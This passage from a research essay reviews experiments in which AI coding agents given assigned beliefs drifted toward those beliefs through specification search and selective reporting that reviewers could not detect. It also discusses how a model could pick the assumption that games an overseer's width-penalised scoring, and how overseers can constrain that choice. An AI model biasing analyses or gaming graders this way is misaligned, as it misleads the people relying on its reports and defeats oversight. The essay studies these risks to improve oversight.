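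The agents' estimates split the same way the human researchers' had. Agents and humans alike estimated how much the probability that someone supports government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of researchers on the two sides had differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. Those of the two groups of agents differed by 2.0, which is 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents' findings also looked far more certain, because their estimates were 5.7 standard errors apart, compared with 0.6 for the humans. The effects the agents reported on the other three questions also leaned towards their assigned beliefs.

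Miao and colleagues then reshuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with attitudes was due to chance. The two groups still disagreed in the expected direction, by 0.8 points. Selection alone can produce a gap like this. Among 100 independent estimates drawn from pure noise, the highest typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the lowest about as far below it. If one agent kept the highest and another kept the lowest, their estimates would be about five standard deviations apart. Specifications fitted to the same survey overlap heavily, so the real spread is smaller.

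A similar gap between the two sides appeared when every agent had to estimate the effect of the same measure of immigration on the same combined welfare score, rather than choosing among six welfare items and several measures of immigration. This suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because the two sides were answering different questions. A similar gap also appeared when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

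### Search and selection

In the logs, the two sides' average estimates were nearly identical in the first round on all four questions. They drifted apart over the next nine rounds, as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. The agents' final choice of which estimate to report widened the gap further, because the reported estimate was closer to an agent's assigned belief than its average estimate in the tenth round. Both the drift and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

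Two agents' notes from the immigration task illustrate the drift. Both agents got small negative estimates from simple regressions. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the estimates, and planned to compare each country with itself over time. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper, and the second is arguably better statistics. The bias lies in which results the agents choose to question. Across all the agents' specifications, comparing countries with themselves made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so this objection didn't reliably lead to the preferred answer, but it did keep the agent searching.

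The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 specifications that had passed a review for serious errors, including some from agents with no assigned belief. Of these specifications, 71% gave a negative effect. With the other choices held equal, measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while measuring it by net arrivals raised them about fivefold. Pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using net arrivals. An agent that prefers a positive effect can therefore get one without making a statistical mistake.

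### What the reviewers saw

Miao and colleagues had a different AI model review all 160 reports, after another agent had repaired faults in how they calculated uncertainty. The reviewing model passed 137, or 86%, and the gaps above come only from those. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each report. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of the reports, or 78%. The reviewers often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed only 69%, so the experiment doesn't show that all the analyses were sound. But the AI reviewer passed the two sides at similar rates, so poor work on one side can't easily explain why the sides disagreed.

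The reviewers read a summary of each chosen specification, which listed the outcome, the measure of immigration, the people and countries included, the adjustments and the statistical method. Miao and colleagues asked them to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently. The reviewers followed this instruction, and they could not detect selection because they never saw the other 99 specifications.

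These summaries resemble the list of assumptions in a set-valued report. Each one described its analysis in detail, but the detail didn't help a reviewer see that the agent had chosen that analysis from a hundred. Miao and colleagues propose judging a reported result by where it falls among the results of many alternative analyses, using a measure they call the m-value.

### A study in which the stated belief did very little

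A month earlier, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had reported quite different results from an experiment on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent it was a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favours tougher immigration laws. The third told it to try various defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

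| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on estimates or verdicts. The two agents' average estimate moved slightly away from the belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Chance could easily explain the few extra supportive verdicts.

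The explicit instruction reversed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex's verdicts and estimates changed little.

Verdicts can flip like this because a run produces many estimates, most of them indistinguishable from zero, and the agent has to reduce them to a yes or a no. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set a rule for doing so in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect on four of the six welfare items. Under the instruction to find support, 8 plans set a rule, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted one from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. The other 12 plans gave no rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support. Another run adopted a new rule after the fact, counting 16 of 18 estimates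 in the hypothesized direction as enough.

The hospital with a correct range but no decision rule was in a similar position. An overseer who checked only Claude Code's estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, using the one estimate each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents with one belief to agents with none, and averaged the estimates from every model the agent fitted. That average misses the effect of choosing which estimate to report, and this choice accounted for a substantial part of the gap between the two beliefs in the first study.

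The agents also worked differently in the two studies. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan before the analysis and were given the belief once, at the top of the prompt. Miao and colleagues' agents had ten rounds and could see the results, and each round began with a reminder to recall their perspective. The two sides hardly differed in the first round, so the two studies' findings may well be consistent about how a belief affects an agent's first attempt.

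The wording probably mattered too. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the pro-immigration agents were also told that they approach empirical analysis from this perspective and trust their own judgement about which findings are most credible. This comes close to giving them permission to select findings. The two studies also used different models, and neither can rule out that newer models resist a stated belief better.

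A third experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, fixing the target quantity each time. One of their questions was whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others that it was plausible made only a modest difference. The researchers urged other agents to look for supporting results and, in the strongest prompt, openly encouraged them to keep trying analyses until one worked. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

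An AI auditor in that experiment read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs under the two prompts that urged agents to find support, and 21% to 23% under the others. Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer, which saw only summaries, found no such difference between its two groups. The two results are hard to compare, because blunt instructions to find support may cause sloppier work. The prompts still shifted the conclusions among the analyses that the auditor approved.

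Repeated chances to look at results and try again are the most plausible reason that a belief alone mattered in one of the three experiments and not in the other two, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

 

For an overseer, the ten-round experiment is also closer to the case that matters most. A model in training makes many attempts too.

### Mistakes without a motive

Agents also choose bad assumptions by mistake. One way to tell these mistakes from choices driven by belief is to give the agent the opposite belief and see whether its answer changes, as Miao and colleagues did. Mistakes should be equally common under either belief.

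Such mistakes are common. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* requires models to give the assumptions and design of an analysis as well as an estimate. In an updated version with 174 questions, GPT-5.3 named the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole specification right in 38%. The most common error was leaving out background characteristics that the analysis had to adjust for. The figures given earlier come from the previous version of the benchmark.

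In 24 cases, all based on one study of home visits to young children, the model treated the data as coming from a randomised trial, although the description did not mention random assignment. The benchmark's developers suspect that the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. On the 40 questions that called for adjusting for background characteristics, the model named the right strategy only 40% of the time, but its estimates had a median error of just 4%. An overseer who graded only the estimates would have missed the false assumption. The same assumption could distort a set-valued report much more, because random assignment narrows the range for an average effect from 100 points to a single value.

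Some of the other failures are milder than one might expect from the 38% figure. In 28 cases, the model chose the right strategy but gave the wrong technical name for the quantity it was estimating. The benchmark also accepts only one specification per question, so it can mark a defensible alternative as wrong. Overall, 83% of the estimates fell within the reference answer's confidence interval.

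*CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) isolated mistakes more cleanly. The researchers made nine models commit to a design before seeing any data, so no model could choose a design based on its result. Each model then wrote code to apply its design to simulated data with the same structure as a published study. Only 15.0% of the runs recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error. When the researchers instead supplied a reference design and detailed conventions for carrying it out, 51.5% did.

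Where the code ran under both designs, success rose from 36% to 98.5%, so most of the remaining failures were probably programs that didn't run. Some of the gain may reflect habits that Claude models share, because Claude agents built the reference designs and the two Claude models did best with them. Without those two models, success rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues later built six more cases, and only the Claude models improved on the last two.

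An overseer who supplies the design can therefore prevent many honest mistakes, whether or not the model has a preference. Even random errors will favour an agent's preferred answer if it rechecks only the results it dislikes, because it won't catch the errors that support that answer.

### Advisers and investors

The experiments described so far studied only the analyst. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) also studied the reader, in an experiment with human participants based on Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of persuasion. An adviser and an investor both see whether a company succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They know that its chief executive changed once, but not when. The investor estimates the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sends the investor an account that gives the year of the change and the chance of success before and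 after it. Some advisers earn more if the investor's estimate is high, some if it is low, and some if it is accurate.

One of Barron and Fries's example companies failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the other seven. An adviser who wants a high estimate can say that a new chief executive arrived after year 4 and has succeeded in five of the six years since, or 83%. An adviser who wants a low estimate can say that the new chief executive arrived after year 8 and has succeeded in one of two years, or 50%. If each adviser also uses the best-fitting success rate for the earlier years, the probability of this exact record is 0.42% under the first account and 0.28% under the second, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

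Advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that the advisers were paid to move them, even when both sides knew that the adviser had no extra information. Accounts that fitted the record better were more persuasive, and advisers adjusted the irrelevant parts of their accounts to improve the fit. In one round, investors chose between an adviser's account and the true process without knowing which was which. They chose the adviser's account 49% of the time, though a third of the advisers in that round earned more for accuracy.

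Barron and Fries tried three protections: telling investors how the adviser earned money, asking them to form their own view first, and hiding the company's record from the adviser. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Disclosure did help investors whose adviser was lying. But about 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict of interest were truthful, and investors who became more suspicious may have discounted the truthful messages too.

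Another of their tests compared investors who saw the whole account with investors who saw only the claimed chance of success under the current chief executive. On average, the explanation made no difference to how far investors moved towards the claim, but a well-fitting explanation made the claim more convincing and a badly fitting one made it less so. Stated assumptions therefore help a reader reject a false claim when the assumptions clash with something she can see. They wouldn't clash in the drug trial, because the data fit a drug that harms nobody just as well as one that harms 40%.

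### Testing ranges directly

All of these experiments asked for single estimates or verdicts rather than identified sets, so they bear on reports that give ranges only by analogy, and the analogy could mislead in either direction. Many of the agents' choices, such as which measure of immigration to use, changed the question, which an overseer who wants a range would normally set. The agents also had to pick one specification, whereas an agent that reports a range can cover several assumptions at once. However, a range with a list of assumptions looks more careful than a single number, so readers might question it less.

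A direct test could use the drug trial or simulated problems like it, where the overseer can compute the sharp range under any assumption an agent is likely to propose. The researchers would randomly assign agents to favour the drug, oppose it or hold no view. They would also vary what the agents must report: a single number, a range under assumptions the agent chooses, or a range under assumptions the overseer fixed beforehand.

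Two measurements would separate steering from error. The first is the distance between each reported range and the sharp range for the assumptions the agent listed, which detects mistakes. The second is the difference between the two sides' reports. Suppose agents who favour the drug assume that it harms at most 10% of patients and report that it helps 20% to 30%, while agents who oppose it assume that it harms at least 30% and report that it helps 50% to 60%. Each report matches the sharp range for its assumptions, so the first measurement is zero, but the two sides' ranges differ by 30 points at both ends.

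| What the agent reports | Gap between the sides if ranges end the steering | Gap if the steering moves into the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Yes | Yes |
| A range under assumptions it chooses | No | Yes |
| A range under fixed assumptions | No | No |

If a gap remained in the last row, the agents would be biasing the range itself, perhaps by leaving out data. If there were no gap in the first row, the assigned beliefs would be too weak to test anything. The researchers should therefore run each version with both a single attempt and ten rounds, which would also help settle the disagreement between Miao et al. and Alizadeh et al.

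They should also ask reviewers who don't know the assigned beliefs to read the reports and say whether the assumptions are acceptable and whether they would approve the drug. Three beliefs, three kinds of report and two procedures make 18 combinations. With 20 agents in each, that is 360 runs. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run. At that price, the agents would cost roughly $600 for each question, and the human reviewers would probably cost far more.

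## Which false assumptions the data can expose

An overseer can't tell from the drug trial alone whether the drug harms nobody or 30% of patients, because both assumptions fit the trial's recovery rates. The hospital's records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug can rule out some assumptions. Combining these records with the trial narrowed the range for the share of patients helped to 30–50%.

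### Refuting "the drug harms nobody"

In the records, 70% of patients recovered, some with the drug and some without it. If the drug harms nobody, those who recovered without it would also have recovered with it, so at least 70% of patients should recover when everyone takes it. In the trial, only 60% did. The drug must therefore harm at least 10% of patients, who would recover without it but not with it.

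Under monotonicity, according to Tian and Pearl's general test, the recovery rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug must lie between the two trial rates, here 40% and 60%. They state that no stricter test is possible, because any trial results and records that pass this test could come from a population in which the drug harms nobody. If 55% of the patients in the records had recovered, no other analysis of the same figures could have refuted monotonicity.

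The trial on its own refutes monotonicity only if fewer patients recover with the drug than without it. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) points out that when a trial passes this check, there is typically no further information about whether monotonicity holds. In studies of two exposures at once, monotonicity cuts the number of response types from 16 to 6, and *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) notes that this has testable consequences in certain cases.

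A model's answer might instead rest on a weaker claim, that the drug never lowers any patient's chance of recovery, though bad luck may still leave someone worse off. Watson and Beckers showed that this claim is testable too. If it is true, each patient's chance of recovery under free choice lies between their chance without the drug and their chance with it. The average of these chances is the recovery rate under free choice, which must therefore fall between the two trial rates. The 70% falls outside that range, so it refutes the weaker claim as well.

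A failed test shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Tian and Pearl note that someone who is sure the drug harms nobody can take it as evidence that the trial and the records cover different populations.

### The most precise assumption that survives

Suppose the model instead assumes that the drug harms at most some percentage of patients. The trial and the records together then give these ranges:

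| Assumed limit on harm | Share helped |
|---|---|
| 0% | No possible answer |
| 5% | No possible answer |
| 10% | Exactly 30% |
| 20% | 30% to 40% |
| 30% or more | 30% to 50% |

The data require at least 10% harmed, so a limit of 10% leaves only one possibility, 10% harmed and 30% helped.

The assumption that the drug harms "at most 10%" of patients gives the most precise answer of any limit the data allow, although it sounds cautious. If the drug harms 25% of patients and helps 45%, the assumption is false and the answer is 15 points too low. Yet an overseer who penalizes reports by one point per unit of width would give this one a perfect score of zero, while the honest "30% to 50%" would get a penalty of 0.2. A model with access to both data sets can calculate which limit gets the best score before it writes the report.

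Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, found the same pattern in a much more general setting. In a small example of the pattern, two very large studies estimate the same effect, both may be biased, and an analyst assumes that the squares of their errors add up to at most 0.04.

| Estimates from the two studies | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
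| 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | No possible answer |

The range shrinks as the two studies disagree more, because disagreement uses up the allowance for error. This leaves less for a bias that both studies share, which moves the answer without showing up in the data. The data can establish a minimum size for the errors but not a maximum.

Andrews and colleagues propose intervals that widen as the estimates disagree more and don't require a limit on the size of the errors. These intervals can be very wide. For estimates of 0.20 and 0.40, the 95% interval extends 1.27 on either side of 0.30. The intervals also depend on an assumption, which in this example is that a bias shared by the two studies is no more likely than an equally large bias that pushes their estimates in opposite directions.

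### Spurious precision

Sampling error makes a false assumption harder to notice. The usual 95% confidence interval contains every answer that a statistical test doesn't reject. If a false assumption pushes the lower end of a range above the upper end, sampling error may still leave a few answers that the test doesn't reject, so the interval is narrow and looks very precise.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients in each trial group and 1,000 in the records, and the observed rates equal the true ones. The lower end of the range, 30%, then has a standard error of 2.1 points. The upper end is 20% plus the assumed limit on harm, and it has a standard error of 2.2 points.

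| Assumed limit on harm | 95% confidence interval for the share helped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25.8% to 34.3% |
| 5% | 25.8% to 29.3% |
| 2% | 25.8% to 26.3% |
| 1% | No answer survives |

With a limit of 2%, the interval is only half a percentage point wide and lies entirely outside the 30% to 50% range that the data allow without the assumption.

*Misspecified Moment Inequality Models* (Andrews and Kwon, 2024) calls this spurious precision. It also finds that tests of a model's assumptions have relatively low power against many false models, so passing one is not necessarily evidence that the assumptions are correct. For a range with one lower and one upper end, the best available test only checks whether the confidence interval is empty (Stoye, 2020, *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*), and the 2% limit would pass it.

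Andrews and Kwon's remedy is to build an interval that also covers a "pseudo-true" value, the answer that comes closest to satisfying the contradictory conditions. Stoye gives a simple version:

1. Extend each estimated end outward by 1.64 standard errors.
2. Take an average of the two ends that gives more weight to the more precise one, and extend it by 1.96 of its own standard errors each way.
3. Report everything that lies in either interval.

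For the 2% limit, the interval in step 1 is empty, and step 2 gives 22.4% to 29.7%. This interval is no longer falsely precise, but it still excludes every answer from 30% to 50%. Its centre, 26.1%, is a compromise between a lower end of 30% and an upper end of 22%. Stoye acknowledges that such a target may be irrelevant to the original question when the model is wrong.

Small samples can also make a true assumption look false. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) warns that the estimated range may be empty even when every assumption holds, and suggests relaxing the conditions until the range is no longer empty. If the drug harmed exactly 10% of patients and we assumed that it harmed at most 10%, the estimated lower end would exceed the upper end in about half of all samples. Small samples can hide a false assumption too. With only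 100 patients per group, the 10-point gap that refutes monotonicity would be 1.5 standard errors instead of 4.7, so a conventional test would fail to reject monotonicity.

### Two ranges from one refuted assumption

A valid range that is too wide leaves out no possible answer, but it is harmless only if some answer is possible. *Discordant relaxations of misspecified models* (Li, Kédagni and Mourifié, 2024) proves that, for a large class of models, whenever the data refute the full set of conditions, an analyst can find two smaller sets of those conditions that the data don't refute but that give ranges with no overlap.

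Suppose three hospitals test a drug, and an analyst assumes that it helps the same share of patients in each.

| Hospital | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Range for the share helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| B | 45% | 25% | 20% to 45% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% to 60% |

No share fits both A and C, so the data refute the assumption. But an analyst who uses only A and B can report 20% to 30%, and one who uses only B and C can report 40% to 45%. Both ranges follow from the assumption, and neither analyst could tell from their range that the assumption is false.

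An analyst who assumes the share is the same everywhere can even get a single number, because the share must then lie within any weighted average of the hospitals' ranges. Giving C five times the weight of A produces a range of 35% to 55%, and giving A five times the weight of C produces 15% to 35%. Only 35% is in both ranges. Other choices of weights can give any number between 30% and 40%, as Li and colleagues proved for problems of this kind.

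Using every condition can be impractical. Economists who study which firms enter a market face more than four billion conditions for each type of market when there are five firms. Li and colleagues simulated a market with three firms, in which one firm lost extra profit when both rivals entered, and analysed it with a model that omitted this effect. As the omitted effect grew, a standard selection of conditions gave a narrower and narrower range for the harm from one competitor, until the range excluded the true value. Two other selections gave ranges above and below it. When the omitted effect was large enough, none of the three ranges overlapped.

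An overseer who computes the sharp range finds it empty and avoids being misled. Li and colleagues suggest that an overseer who can't compute it build the range in several ways and check whether the results conflict.

They also propose a way to rescue a refuted model. The analyst drops just enough conditions to remove the contradiction, does this in every possible way, and reports all the resulting ranges together. For the three hospitals, this gives "20% to 30%, or 40% to 45%". However, the result depends on how she lists the conditions. If she counts every weighted average as a separate condition, the answer becomes 30% to 40%. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) offers a different method, whose result doesn't depend on which inequalities the analyst uses to describe the model.

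In their application, Li and colleagues estimated the effect of college on earnings for 1,230 white American men, using parents' education as the instrument. The data refuted the assumption that parents' education doesn't directly affect earnings. They then allowed parents' education to raise earnings directly up to some level of schooling, and kept the lowest level that the data didn't reject. The estimated effect of college on log wages ran from −0.06 to 0.27, compared with −1.88 to 0.27 when they allowed a direct effect at every level.

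The narrower range is much more useful, but it comes from the strictest assumption that the test did not reject. In the drug example, the same procedure would set the limit on harm at 10% and give an answer of exactly 30%.

### Choosing the weights

Contradictions in the data also give an analyst more freedom when she reports a single estimate. Suppose two trials find average effects of 14 and 26 points, each with a standard error of 3, and she assumes the true effect is the same in both. The most precise estimate is the plain average, 20 points, with a standard error of 2.1. But she could say she trusts one trial more and give it extra weight.

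The J-statistic measures how strongly the data contradict her assumption. Here it is the squared gap between the trials divided by the variance of that gap, or 144/18 = 8. In general, it measures how far a model's best fit is from the chosen moments (summary figures from the data), relative to sampling error.

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, proved that this statistic also measures how far she can move the estimate by changing the weights. If she accepts a standard error up to √(1 + τ²) times the smallest possible one, she can report any estimate within

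τ × √J × (smallest standard error)

of the most precise estimate. With τ = 1, her standard error may rise by 41%, and the formula gives 2.83 × 2.12, or 6 points either way. She can report anything from 14 to 26. Had the trials agreed exactly, J would be zero and no weights would move the estimate.

They also proved that for any value of the effect, some choice of weights puts the estimate at least about √J standard errors away. When √J exceeds 1.96, an analyst who chooses the weights can reject any hypothesized effect at the usual 5% level. In this example, she could reject even 20 points, the best estimate from both trials, by using only one trial.

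These results hold in large samples when the model's errors are about as large as the sampling error and the weights are unrestricted. They apply to a fixed list of moments, so an analyst who can also choose the moments, as in the work of Andrews and Sanders, has even more freedom.

The standard test based on J often misses this problem because its threshold rises with the number of moments. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for ten specifications from six articles in the *American Economic Review*. The test rejected only one at the 5% level, but √J was above 1.96 in four. Of the 22 articles in their sample that used more moments than they needed, only three reported J or the test. An overseer could require a model to report J whenever it combines several sources into one estimate.

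### Testing an instrument

Pearl's 1995 paper *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013) derived a test that sometimes works for checking whether a variable is a valid instrument. Many economists had long thought such a test was impossible, because validity depends on unobserved causes.

Suppose researchers decide at random which patients to offer a drug, but patients can refuse it or get it elsewhere. The offer is an instrument if it affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. Suppose also that 55% of the patients offered the drug recover without taking it, while 60% of those not offered it neither take it nor recover.

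If the offer is a valid instrument, a patient who wouldn't take the drug in either case must have the same outcome in both. So nobody can belong to both groups, and the two percentages can't add up to more than 100%. They add up to 115%, so the offer must have affected recovery in some other way, perhaps through patients' psychological reactions. Pearl's general inequality, for a treatment value x, an outcome y and an instrument value z, is

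Σ over y of [ max over z of P(x, y | z) ] ≤ 1, for every x.

Pearl compares this test to Bell's inequality in physics, which limits the correlations that hidden common causes can explain. The test detects only very bad instruments. If the percentages had been 40% and 50%, the offer would have passed even if it had a direct effect on some patients.

A stricter test is possible if we also assume that nobody takes the drug only when researchers don't offer it. Everyone who goes without the drug despite an offer would then also go without it if there were no offer. So the share of patients who both go without the drug and recover can't be higher in the group with an offer than in the group without one. If it is higher, the added assumption may be the only false one.

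Pearl suspected that an instrument's validity can't be tested when the treatment is continuous, such as a dose. Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved that even unlimited data can't refute it in models that don't restrict how the variables affect each other. Roughly, the offer can change every patient's dose, so these changes can explain any direct effect of the offer. With a yes-or-no treatment, many patients may get the same treatment with or without the offer, so a change in treatment can't explain a direct effect on them.

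Extra assumptions make a test possible again. Gunsilius showed that assuming continuity is enough, for example that tiny changes in dose don't cause sudden jumps in the outcome. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for models in which separate influences on the outcome add up. Under further conditions, it detects every invalid instrument. But a valid instrument may fail one of these tests because the added assumption is false.

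Sorting doses into a few categories doesn't avoid the problem. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Sun, 2020) develops a test for treatments with several values and shows that merging some of those values can make a valid instrument invalid. In the irrigation story, the subsidy might persuade farmers who already irrigate to use more water. If the data record only whether a farmer irrigates, the subsidy would then affect erosion without changing the recorded treatment.

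### False assumptions that pass every test

Suppose the drug harms 25% of patients, but a model assumes that it harms exactly 15%. Some population in which the drug does harm 15% would produce the same trial results and records as the real one. A test uses only the data, so it must reject the assumption equally often in both populations. If the test rejects true assumptions at most 5% of the time, it also rejects this false one at most 5% of the time, however many patients the hospital adds.

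Andrews, Chen and Tecchio distinguish a model that fails to fit the data from one that is wrong about how the data relate to the quantity of interest. A model that fails to fit the data is always wrong about that relationship too, but a model can fit perfectly and still give the wrong answer. In an extreme case from Pearl, the instrument, treatment and outcome follow a joint normal distribution. A linear instrument model then always fits exactly, even though its estimate may have nothing to do with the real causal process.

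The table applies this to common assumptions about the drug, using the trial and the records together.

| Assumption | What would contradict it | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| The drug harms nobody | Recovery in the records outside the two trial rates | Fails: 70% is above 60% |
| Patients who choose the drug respond to it like everyone else, on average | Different recovery rates with the drug in the trial and the records | Fails: 60% against 90% |
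| The trial and the records cover the same population | Trial rates outside the limits that the records set | Passes: 60% is between 45% and 95%, and 40% is between 25% and 75% |
| A patient's two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 | An implied share helped outside 30% to 50% | Fails: it implies 24% |
| A patient's two outcomes are independent | An implied share helped outside 30% to 50% | Passes: it implies 36% |
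| The drug harms exactly 15% | An implied share helped outside 30% to 50% | Passes: it implies 35% |

The failures depend on the assumption of a shared population, except in the row that tests it. That assumption passes its test easily because the limits are so wide. Tian and Pearl note that even if the average recovery rates had matched, the data couldn't test the stronger assumption that people's choices are unrelated to their response types.

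The data rule out a correlation of 0.5 but are consistent with any value from about −0.58 to 0.25, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The trial alone wouldn't rule out any assumption in the table, so the overseer has to test a model's assumptions against all the data the model had.

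## Ways to restrict the choice of assumptions

Even together, the trial and the records are consistent with both "the drug harms exactly 15%" and "the drug harms exactly 25%". A model can give either answer without contradicting the data, so the overseer has to restrict the choice.

### A fixed menu

She can write the assumptions herself and leave the model only the arithmetic. If one set of assumptions doesn't suit every case, she can give the model a short list to choose from. For drug trials, the list might have one assumption for drugs from a class with a long safety record, that the drug harms at most 10% of patients, and another for all other drugs, that there is no limit on the share harmed. The running example then has two possible ranges, 20% to 30% and 20% to 60%.

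Software makes menus of assumptions easy to build. Bellot's package offers named assumptions, such as "this variable never falls when that one rises", and detects when a combination of them contradicts the data.

The model can still influence how a case is matched to the menu. For example, it can describe a new drug as a close relative of a well-tested one and get the narrow range. Models also mismatch cases by accident, as when GPT-5.3 mistook a study of home visits for a randomised trial. But the overseer can compute the range under both possible entries and check the match only if the choice between them would change the decision. She can also compare matches across many cases to see whether one company's drugs are repeatedly placed in the safe class.

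A menu can also be wrong. If a drug from the safe class harms 15% of patients, it helps 35%, so the 20% to 30% range doesn't include the true figure. The overseer's mistake then affects every report on that class of drug, and the model can't correct it.

### A ladder of ranges

Instead of choosing one limit on harm, the model can report the range for each of several limits. With the trial alone and at most a share d of patients harmed, the range is 0.2 to 0.2 + d, for d up to 0.4:

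| Assumed limit on harm | Share helped |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% to 25% |
| 10% | 20% to 30% |
| 20% | 20% to 40% |
| 40% or no limit | 20% to 60% |

A doctor who is confident that the drug harms no more than 5% of patients can choose the row for that assumption herself and read off the answer.

*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) gives a method for building such ladders for many causal questions about variables with finitely many values. The analyst names the doubtful assumption and sets an upper limit, such as 5%, on the share of people for whom it may fail. A limit of 0% restores the original assumption, and a limit of 100% drops it. For each limit, the software searches all models that fit the data, so the range is sharp if the search finishes.

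The method covers three kinds of assumption. The first limits how one variable may respond to another, as monotonicity does. The second rules out a direct effect, for example by assuming that an offer of treatment affects recovery only through the treatment. The third rules out hidden common causes.

A ladder can also add assumptions of different kinds. In one of Bellot's examples, a treatment affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable. If a single hidden trait may affect all three, the treatment helps between 0% and 65% of people. If one hidden trait links the treatment to the intermediate variable and another, unrelated one links the intermediate variable to the outcome, the upper end falls to 60%. If the treatment also never lowers the intermediate variable, the upper end falls to 45%. The reader can see how much each assumption narrows the range, but adding the assumptions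 in a different order could change how much each one seems to contribute.

The direction of the ladder also matters. Every row of the table above includes 20%, so a casual reader may take 20% for the safest answer. If the ladder instead assumes that the drug harms at least a share d of patients, the ranges run from 20% + d to 60%, and every row includes 60%. Both ladders are correct, and both contain the full range of 20% to 60%. The overseer should ask for both, or for the general rule that if the drug harms between a and b of patients, it helps between 20% + a and 20% + b.

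### Breakdown points

A hospital may care more about one conclusion, such as "the drug helps fewer than half of patients", than about the whole ladder. The share helped is 20 points higher than the share harmed, so this conclusion holds as long as the share harmed stays below the breakdown point of 30%.

Masten and Poirier (2017) work out this approach for two assumptions at once in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. They start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it. In the drug trial, suppose that faulty randomisation may have distorted the 20-point gap between the recovery rates by up to b points. The conclusion that the drug helps fewer than half of patients then follows as long as b plus the percentage harmed is below 30. If the gap may be off by 10 points, the conclusion follows only if the drug harms fewer than 20% of patients. The line between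 the combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion and those that don't is called a breakdown frontier.

Masten and Poirier applied this to survey data from northern Uganda on how having been a child soldier affects wages. They relaxed two assumptions. The first was random assignment, which they relaxed by letting a person's chance of becoming a soldier, given what she would have earned, differ by up to c from the share of soldiers among people with the same recorded characteristics. The second was rank invariance, which says that people would rank in the same order by earnings whether all or none of them had been soldiers. They let this fail for a share t of people. Sufficiently weak conclusions held under failures of both assumptions. Some stronger ones held up fairly well when rank invariance failed, but not necessarily when random assignment did.

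*Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) derives similar frontiers for studies that use an instrument. It measures the relaxation of monotonicity as the share of people who would do the opposite of what the instrument encourages.

Breakdown points are useful for grading because the data determine them exactly, apart from sampling error, even when the data narrow the counterfactual answer only to a range. In the drug trial, the breakdown point is 50% minus the average effect, so the overseer can check it from the two recovery rates.

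The model can still choose which conclusion to test. "Fewer than 55% are helped" is true as long as the drug harms fewer than 35% of patients, while "fewer than a third are helped" is true only if it harms fewer than about 13%. To prevent this, the overseer should pick the conclusion that the decision depends on. Suppose the hospital counts harming one patient as heavily as helping two, and the drug's cost per patient equals 5% of the value of helping one patient. Treating everyone is then worthwhile as long as the drug harms fewer than 15% of patients.

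### Who chooses the scale

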